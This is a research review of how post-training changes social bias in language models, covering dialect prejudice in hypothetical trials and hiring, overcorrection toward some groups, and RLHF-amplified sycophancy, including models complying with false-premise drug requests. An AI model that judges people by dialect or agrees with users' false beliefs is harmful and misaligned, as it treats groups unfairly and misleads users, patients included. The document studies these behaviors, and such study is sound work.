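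The overall score is steady, but the scores for some categories moved slightly in opposite directions. Between the start and end of post-training, which covers everything from SFT onwards, OLMo 2 1B's score for race fell from 0.600 to 0.563, while its score for nationality rose from 0.532 to 0.579. A score of 0.5 is not a reliable neutral point. Before training, when its weights were random and it had learned no stereotypes, the model scored 0.207 on religion and 0.569 on gender, presumably because of the length and wording of the sentences. The finished model's 0.441 on religion therefore does not prove that it leans against religious stereotypes. Changes between stages are better evidence than distance from 0.5.

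A stable score could still conceal a change in how the model arrives at its preferences. Yahia and colleagues looked for one by activation patching, which takes three runs. The first run processes a sentence normally and records the model's internal activations. The second adds random noise to the word for the group, which weakens the preference for the stereotype. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one of the original activations, to see how much of the preference comes back:

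$$\text{NIE} = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}$$

$L$ is the average per-token difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and the contrary one. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is 1 if restoring the activation brings back the whole preference and 0 if it brings back none of it.

In cross-model patching, the researchers restored activations from a different version of the same model, putting the base model's activations into the aligned model's noisy run and vice versa. In small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, these activations worked about as well as the model's own. For the group word in the first layer, the NIE differed by at most 0.024. If alignment had rewritten the internal representation of the group, the other version's activations should have worked less well.

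That is decent evidence that alignment left the associations in place, but it has two weaknesses. First, post-training had barely changed the weights of these models, so similar first-layer activations are not very surprising. Second, in OLMo 2 1B, the noise removed only about 40% of the gender preference. The rest may come from traces of the group that the noise did not hide, or from something unrelated to the group, such as one trait word being more common than another.

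Yahia and colleagues also found that the base model released as OLMo 2 1B is apparently not the one its developers went on to align. The released base model's weights have almost no similarity to the aligned model's, whereas those of a different checkpoint match closely. A researcher who compared the two released versions would have credited alignment with differences that it did not cause.

Associations with dialect were similarly stubborn. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B themselves and tested it for covert bias with a method that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had developed. The model reads a message in African American English, followed by the words "He is", and the researchers record the probability it gives to a trait such as "lazy". They then do the same with a message that has the same meaning in Standard American English.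 The association score for trait $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two versions of message $i$, $n$ is the number of messages and $p$ is the model's probability for the trait. A positive score links the trait with African American English.

Barnhart and colleagues plotted these scores against ratings of how favorable each trait is. The base model's curve was U-shaped, with very good and very bad traits linked to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. An unbiased model would have a flat line at zero. The curve kept its general shape after training with DPO, ORPO (which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model) or RLOO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt). Training for longer, using other preference data or starting from another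 base model, Mistral 7B, did not fundamentally change it either. Overt bias, which the researchers tested by naming a race in the prompt, changed more.

Preference training may still be able to remove covert bias, since the preference data here concerned helpfulness, harmlessness and safety in general and did not reward equal treatment of dialects. When the researchers translated 74,806 of the examples into African American English, the scores shifted somewhat but the overall pattern remained. They also trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and training all the weights might have had a larger effect. Meta's own aligned version, Llama 3 Instruct, had a flatter curve, but it linked nearly every trait with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues regard this as a new bias, but a shift that affects good and bad traits alike is hard to call prejudice.

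### Choices and stories

Choosing whom to interview is more like making a decision about a patient or defendant than comparing two sentences is. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked models which of two applicants to interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, across 76 occupations. The software allowed only the two names as answers, so the test also worked on base models that could not hold a conversation.

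They compared the base and finished versions of ten models. On average, the penalty for older applicants was 3.6 percentage points larger in the finished version, and it grew in eight of the ten models. The changes for race and sex were smaller, and a few unusual models accounted for most of them. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, the researchers could also test the stages in between. The table gives the effect of each characteristic on the chance of an interview, in percentage points:

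| Applicant | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Female | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Black | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The age penalty doubled during SFT, while a small preference for Black applicants disappeared. The later changes are small enough to be chance.

SFT also made the model better at matching applicants to jobs. The weight it gave to relevant skills rose by half, and the weight it gave to a relevant job title more than doubled. Some of the extra age penalty may therefore come from the model choosing less randomly, which would strengthen all its preferences. But its preferences for women and Black applicants did not grow.

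Finished models also made more similar choices than base models did. Bone and colleagues counted applicants as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The base models shut out 5.6% of applicants and the finished models 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but the finished models shut out a larger share of older applicants (20.1%) than of younger ones (14.5%). An older applicant rejected by one employer's model would therefore often be rejected by another's.

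Training affects stories differently. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. The odds that the model made the character a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times in the finished model. If half of the base model's characters were women, the share would be 70% after SFT and 76% in the finished model. If only 2% were women, the share in the finished model would still be only 6%.

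The model therefore wrote about women more often, but it still associated the same occupations with each gender. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of women was higher than in the American workforce. The SFT data does not obviously explain the increase, since words for women were only 7.7% more common in it than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

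The comparison with the base model has a flaw that is hard to avoid. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to continue but told the later versions to write a story, so part of the jump at SFT could come from the change in prompt. The later stages all had the same prompt, but their estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.72 to 3.11 after SFT and 2.14 to 4.62 for the finished model.

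When the prompt did state the character's sex, stories about men became more varied in content at every stage of alignment. Stories about women became slightly more varied after SFT, but after the final stage they were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

### Why fine-tuning can overwrite what preference training keeps

The mathematics of the two stages suggests why SFT can make a bigger difference. Suppose that a share $q$ of the example answers to some question take view A, and that the model gives A with probability $p$. The SFT loss for that question is

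$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest when $p = q$. The model's original leaning does not appear in the solution. Preference training, by contrast, multiplies the model's starting odds, so evenly split labels leave a leaning in place. To bring odds of 99 to 1 down to even, the reward for the other answer must be higher by $\beta \ln 99$. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.1, this takes labels that favor the other answer about 61% of the time.

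Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. From these they built training sets with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers from one group, and trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. Their measure was

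$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the majority answer of the first and second group. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often.

A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought every model back to 0.5, whatever the strength of its initial preference. DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Both results fit the formulas. Sequences that combined DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores sampled answers against one another, were even worse at removing a preference.

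The formulas explain less well why the models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data, since SFT should reproduce the balance of opinion in that data. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time on the questions that training had covered. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers instead of counting only each model's most probable one, so the counting method doesn't fully explain it. The effect was strongest when training ended with SFT or DPO and weakest when it ended with GRPO. Letting the model reason before it answered brought its agreement close to the balance in the data.

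A model's training history also affected how easily its preference could be changed. Llama 3.1 8B models that leaned Republican after both their first and last stages changed only 2% of their answers under the Override intervention. Models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Republican only after the last changed 10%. Two models can therefore have similar scores on a bias test but differ in how easily someone can shift their answers.

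SFT also trains a model to copy anything objectionable in the preferred replies, while preference training can use the contrast with the rejected ones. In Li and colleagues' data, an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. This may explain why their models' output became slightly more toxic after SFT and less toxic again after PPO or DPO, with almost no net change.

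Developers can also pass a preference on to a model without including any examples of it in the training data. Liu and colleagues used models with political and other preferences to produce training data for smaller models, which picked up the preferences even when the data contained no explicit opinion questions. Counting words or opinions in an SFT dataset may therefore miss some of what a model will learn from it.

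### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Models and data after pre-training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B to 6.9B, Llama-7B; Anthropic's preference data | Saying "yes" to stereotypes | More than doubles, mostly at SFT |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B; several preference datasets | Traits linked with a dialect | Pattern largely unchanged |
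| Yahia and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1B to 13B; developers' own data | Probability of stereotyped sentences | Forms early in pre-training, then hardly moves |
| Bone and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B; developers' own data | Choice of job applicant | Age penalty doubles at SFT |
| Gadhia and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B; developers' own data | Sex of invented characters | More women, same occupational stereotypes |
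| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B; controlled mixes of opinions | Agreement with each group's views | SFT resets a preference, DPO largely keeps it |

The sharpest conflict, in which one score doubles and another doesn't change, is probably due to how bias was measured. A model can become much more likely to say yes while the probabilities it gives to sentences stay the same. The results for age conflict in a similar way. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.604 on the 91 sentence pairs about age before SFT, after SFT and at the end of training, but the age penalty in Olmo 3's hiring choices doubled. These are different models, one far larger than the other, so the measure may not be the whole explanation. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would help to settle it. The test that asks for a choice is more relevant to a hospital or court.

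Barnhart and colleagues also concluded that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that it can wipe out a preference. DPO raised the average link between traits and African American English by about 19% when Barnhart and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, but by only about 5% when they applied SFT first. The two findings probably differ because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on differently worded versions of the questions they later asked, while Barnhart and colleagues used 100,000 general instructions that were not designed to change attitudes to dialect. Part of the 19% rise may also come from the base model learning to answer at all.

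The separate effect of preference training remains unclear. It made little difference to hiring choices, and the further rise in female characters after SFT is uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that DPO strongly exaggerates an imbalance in its data, but the other studies did not measure the imbalance in their preference data on the questions they tested. Small effects could mean that DPO does little to stereotypes, or only that those datasets contained little relevant to them.

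Researchers also disagree about where to intervene. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen in pre-training. Their results make this look difficult, since removing Reddit text improved the gender scores but moved the race scores in opposite directions on their two tests. Liu and colleagues intervened after pre-training and could move a model's opinions almost anywhere on questions that their training data covered. On other questions, the shift was smaller and leveled off once the data was more lopsided than about 70 to 30. None of the six studies compared training stages on triage, legal advice or sentencing, so it is unknown how far training on one set of medical or legal cases would carry over to others.

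## Why a model can pass bias tests and still treat groups differently

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question gave no basis for choosing between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. But when it was asked to write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post.

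Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group or states a stereotype, while covert bias appears only through indirect cues such as dialect or word association. Alignment tends to change a model's answers more than its associations, so a model may respond well when a prompt mentions race but badly when race is only implied by a defendant's words.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

Linguists measure prejudice against dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models as matched guise probing in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and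 its translation begins "I am so happy".

The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to a trait as the next word. To calculate the association score, which Barnhart and colleagues later used, they divided the trait's probability after the original by its probability after the translation, took the logarithm, and averaged the results. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after every original and 1% after every translation, the score is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect made no difference on average. Common words don't score higher, because a word's general frequency affects both probabilities equally and cancels out.

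Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the traits it linked most strongly with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

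They then set up hypothetical trials. The prompt said that a person was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be", "She should be" or "They should be". Across the models, the rate of convictions was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. In a version where the person had committed first-degree murder, the rates of death sentences were 27.7% and 22.8%. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the results for each family:

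| Model | Convictions, African American English | Convictions, Standard English | Death sentences, African American English | Death sentences, Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

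These trials were very artificial, because the tweets had nothing to do with any crime and the models saw no other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues left evidence out deliberately to measure the effect of dialect alone, so the experiment can't show how much dialect would matter alongside a full case file. For each outcome, they divided its probability with the tweet by its probability without a tweet, then counted the outcome with the higher result as the decision. A "conviction" therefore means that the tweet pushed the model towards conviction more than towards acquittal, so the percentages are not ordinary conviction rates. They also combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differ in topic as well as dialect, although the two sets gave similar results overall.

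### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the study trained on human feedback, and they had the widest gap between the traits they openly associated with Black people and those they associated with African American English. To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. For each model, they averaged people's favorability ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five traits it linked most strongly with African Americans.

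When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.221 for GPT-3 to 1.047 for GPT-3.5. (The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the preprint's negative value fits the reported test statistic better.) GPT-3's top traits included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When only the dialect indicated the group, the average was −1.146 for GPT-3 and −1.029 for GPT-3.5, not a significant change, though with nine prompts per model the comparison could have missed a modest change in either direction. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes, which is true only in the sense that the overt stereotypes improved and the covert ones did not.

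Hofmann and colleagues treat the comparison as isolating the effect of human feedback, but the two models differed in other ways that could have affected the results. GPT-3.5 also went through supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI built it on a newer base model trained on a mixture of text and code. Barnhart and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same base model themselves, and its dialect associations largely kept their pattern. The main conclusion therefore has better support than this one comparison provides.

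### Tests on newer models

Prejudice against African American English has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the speaker hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen were also less likely to call the speaker intelligent.

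The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because a model may only be reflecting the convention that people use standard English at work. Törnberg disagrees, arguing that the penalty has no linguistic basis. The judgements about intelligence are harder to defend, because the two versions had the same content. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may be less natural than the tweets in the original study.

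*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the original tweet pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The paper reports the gap for each trait as Cohen's $d$, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated the standard English versions as more articulate, with $d$ between 0.59 and 0.69. When DeepSeek rated both versions side by side, its effect sizes grew by 52% on average.

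In side-by-side ratings, labelling a tweet as African American English increased the bias of DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies used different prompts. Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named Black people and contained no dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues' prompts included both the label and the tweet itself. A model could respond favorably to the word "Black" and still rate a text in the dialect lower, with or without a label.

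Safety training may depend too heavily on explicit keywords, as Haq and Saldías infer in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). They tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B on 2,219 prompts about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user introduced himself as a Black man, but they almost never refused when the request was in African American English. However, the study used a single opening line for each dialect, and the one for African American English started with "Yo", so the informal wording may have caused some of the difference. The study also included no base models, so it doesn't prove that safety training played a role.

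### Word associations and choices between two people

Bai and colleagues looked for covert bias with word lists. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to time how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with a written task in which the model receives a shuffled list and writes one of two group words next to each item. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

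Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the words for the two groups, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the lists of words the stereotype links with each group, and $N(s,X)$ is the number of words in $X$ that the model paired with $s$. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means the pairings lean neither way. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five of seven arts subjects and "boy" next to five of seven sciences, for a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

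The researchers gave this test to eight models they describe as value-aligned: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Llama. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Racial bias was the strongest, and larger models tended to show more bias.

In the relative decision test, a model writes profiles of two people and then divides two options between them. For example, GPT-4 described a married couple called Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give weddings to Julia. Across the eight models, the decisions showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less than the word lists did. The bias usually went against the disadvantaged group, but the models favored gay candidates. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions but refused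 none of the word lists.

GPT-4 showed less bias when it assessed one person at a time and answered yes or no. For favorable options, its ratio of yes to no was almost the same for disadvantaged people (0.97) as for others (0.93). For unfavorable options, the ratio was 0.85 for disadvantaged people and 0.59 for others, so it was still more likely to assign something undesirable to a disadvantaged person. Side-by-side tests are therefore most relevant where an institution uses a model to choose between people, such as two patients who need the same bed. A system that assesses each patient separately may show less bias.

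GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This figure probably overstates the link, because GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt and its word pairings could have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the decisions to mirror the word lists. They suggest that preference training may amplify bias in comparisons because the training is based on comparisons, but they tested no base models.

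### Whether "black" means a race or a color

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, did test a model before and after alignment. They gave the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B prompts from a set of 9,232. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt asks the model to match the words itself. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence or for good and bad traits. These are the shares of answers that fitted the stereotype:

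| Type of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the model's open agreement with stereotypes but made its word pairings more stereotyped. Both effects may be smaller than they appear. The base model's 49.6% agreement rate is about what random answers would produce, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer the question at all. The researchers also always took the model's most probable answer, which turns even a slight preference into a definite choice. The increase in stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4% could therefore mean that the aligned model followed a similar preference more consistently, rather than that its association became stronger.

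Pairing "black" with unpleasant things may have nothing to do with people, since "black" and "white" are also colors. The experiment by Sun and colleagues largely supports this explanation. When they added a prefix saying that the words were colors, the aligned model's rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without the prefix. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, which leans against the stereotype. Bai and colleagues likewise found less bias with African and Arab names than with the word "black", and none with Asian or Hispanic names.

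Sun and colleagues accept that the aligned model reads the words as colors. They argue that alignment trains a model to be careful about race, but this caution doesn't take effect when the model fails to recognize an ambiguous word as racial. They count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. The model fails by that standard, but the result is poor evidence of how it would treat a Black patient or defendant, because "a Black man aged 50" in a medical record clearly refers to race. This ambiguity doesn't affect the findings on dialect or the choice between Julia and Ben, which involve no color words.

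To look for the mechanism, the researchers used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts. They then asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or color, and put the saved activations in place of those for the masked word. Their race-blind score is

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

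where each $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of that answer, averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the saved activations made "color" the more likely answer.

The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, 0.189 for words labelled as colors and −0.345 for names. The base model's scores were all close to zero (−0.022, −0.022 and −0.038). Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model represents both meanings and that alignment makes the racial one less likely. But the base model scored names almost the same as labelled colors, although names like DeShawn clearly signal race. The question may have worked badly on a model not trained to answer questions.

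The steering experiment is better evidence because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the aligned 8B model as it processed the implicit prompts. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, and the link with guilt fell from 100% to 82.5%. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated the words as races, which reduced the rate of stereotyped answers to 42.4%.

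Making the model represent race therefore reduces the bias, but steering still left it far above 50%, so a missing representation of race is at most part of the explanation. The choice of model is also a weakness. Sun and colleagues set out to explain why a model with largely unbiased answers to explicit prompts gives biased answers to implicit ones, but they tested their explanation on the aligned 8B model, which gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

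### When models favor the disadvantaged group

Aligned models sometimes favor members of a disadvantaged group when the prompt names that group. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, tested Claude 2 with yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to approve a loan. When everything else was the same, the model tended to favor women and non-white people and to disfavor older people.

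Rozado tested 20 newer models for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published in January 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The models chose between two people based on documents such as application letters and medical reports. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the man's and woman's details swapped. In 12 scenarios where being chosen benefited the person, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. This fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed the field stating each person's sex but kept the names.

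The models showed a statistically significant preference for women in 10 of the 12 scenarios. The two exceptions, triage priority and organ allocation, were both medical. In 12 other scenarios, where being chosen was bad for the person, such as arrests and harsher sentences, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. Only blame for a relationship conflict showed a significant difference by sex. The preference for women in other fields is therefore a poor predictor of how models will treat women and men in medicine or criminal justice. Wong's triage experiment found a large difference in the opposite direction, with models much less likely to send a young woman to the emergency room.

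Race had very little effect in Rozado's tests. White candidates did slightly worse in the favorable scenarios, but the difference disappeared when the field stating ethnicity was removed. The order of the candidates mattered more than race or sex. Models chose the first person listed in 57.2% of the favorable decisions about men and women. Order cannot explain the preference for women, because each sex came first equally often. Language models had written all the documents, so the results might differ with real applications and records.

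Törnberg's study found favoritism and prejudice in the same models. When biographies differed only in the name, all 19 models were more likely to call a person with a Black name hireable than one with a White name, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 were less likely to call the person with the Black name self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, although the gap was significant in only seven. An employer who tested only whether names affected hiring recommendations would not detect the penalty for dialect.

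### Whether alignment causes the favoritism

A common explanation is overcorrection, in which training against discrimination makes a model favor the groups that the training was meant to protect. Most of the evidence is indirect. Törnberg tested only finished models and infers overcorrection from the contrast between names, which auditors often check, and dialect, which they rarely check. Rozado discusses several possible sources of bias, from pre-training text to hidden instructions, without testing any of them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that all 22 gender biases it detected favored women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored minorities. It describes overcorrection as a hypothesis and suggests comparing a base model with its aligned version as one clean test.

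*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares ten base models with matched versions trained to follow instructions. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants, across 177 occupations. In a regression on those choices, being a woman had a weight of 0.025 in the base models and 0.149 in the instruction-trained versions, where zero would mean no effect. This is direct evidence that the later training increased a slight preference for women that the base models already had.

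The increase was much smaller in Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment. Finished models were 1.1 percentage points more favorable to women than their base models, and leaving out Nemotron Nano 3 reduced this to 0.5 points. On race, the largest changes brought models closer to equal treatment. Gemma 3 went from a penalty of 7.1 points for Black applicants to one of 0.2, and Granite 4 from a penalty of 6.5 points to a preference of 1.0. These changes look like corrections with little or no overshoot. Gadhia and colleagues also found more female characters in fiction after each training stage, but that preference may not carry over to decisions about real people.

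Alignment in the broad sense, including supervised fine-tuning, can therefore increase favoritism towards women in hiring. Anti-discrimination training may be responsible, but this is an inference, since the finished models differ from their base models in many other ways. Alignment may also make a model apply all its existing preferences more consistently, which would enlarge a small preference for women without any attempt to correct for discrimination. To separate these explanations, a developer could train the same base model with and without the examples about discrimination and compare the two versions' decisions.

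## Agreeing with the user and deciding whose values count

A model with no bias of its own can still give a biased recommendation by agreeing with a biased user. Preference training can strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy, because labellers often like agreement. A model can also give unethical advice because of how it ranks lives, costs and people's wishes when recommending who gets a kidney or how aggressively to treat a cancer. It applies some ranking even if nobody at the developer or the hospital chose one.

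### How labels come to reward agreement

Suppose that a user's message contains a false belief and that the SFT model agrees with it with probability $p$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what RLHF does to that probability. At the optimum it becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the SFT model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $p$ is 20%, $\beta$ is 0.1 and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correcting one, $p'$ is about 40%. If the SFT model agrees only 1% of the time, the same gap raises the figure to less than 3%, so a model that reliably gives the right answer has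 some protection. The exponential also exaggerates high scores. A few unusually attractive agreeing answers can therefore be enough to increase agreement, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

The reward gap comes from the labels, and in particular from comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarize these as an average of log-odds:

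$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1)}\right]$$

If $B$ is positive, the reward model favors agreement on average, provided the Bradley-Terry model describes labellers' choices accurately. Strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. Then $B$ is $0.9\ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1\ln(0.01/0.99)$, or about −0.09. The reward slightly favors correction, even though labellers preferred agreement in most pairs.

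Labellers may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. A doctor does both when she gives a thumbs-up to a reply to her own question.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers added hints from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and the researchers scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO also agreed with users' errors more often than its SFT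 version did. Few studies of sycophancy isolate preference training as this last comparison does, but the questions covered general knowledge, not medicine or law.

The same mathematics suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$$

whenever this is positive. In the example above it is 0.1, exactly the size of the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. A developer would need a reliable detector of agreement and would have to know which prompts contain a false belief. Both are difficult if the user only implies the belief.

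### False premises and wrong hints in medicine

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether five language models would comply with requests based on false premises about drugs. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, for example, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. Each model received 50 requests based on such pairs. The models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in earlier work, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the results. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, but it refused only 21.

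Changing the prompt helped some models more than others. When the prompt said the model could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models behaved much as before. Adding a cue to recall the facts about the drugs brought both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to 47 refusals with the correct explanation. Llama 3 70B reached 46 refusals and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama 3 8B gave 33 refusals without the right reason. Chen and colleagues point out that such a cue is hard to use widely because someone has to foresee which fact the user will get wrong.

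They then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals, and tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79 of them. Llama 3 8B's rose from 30 to 99, with the correct reason in 70. The improvement carried over to false premises about singers, writers and places, and scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

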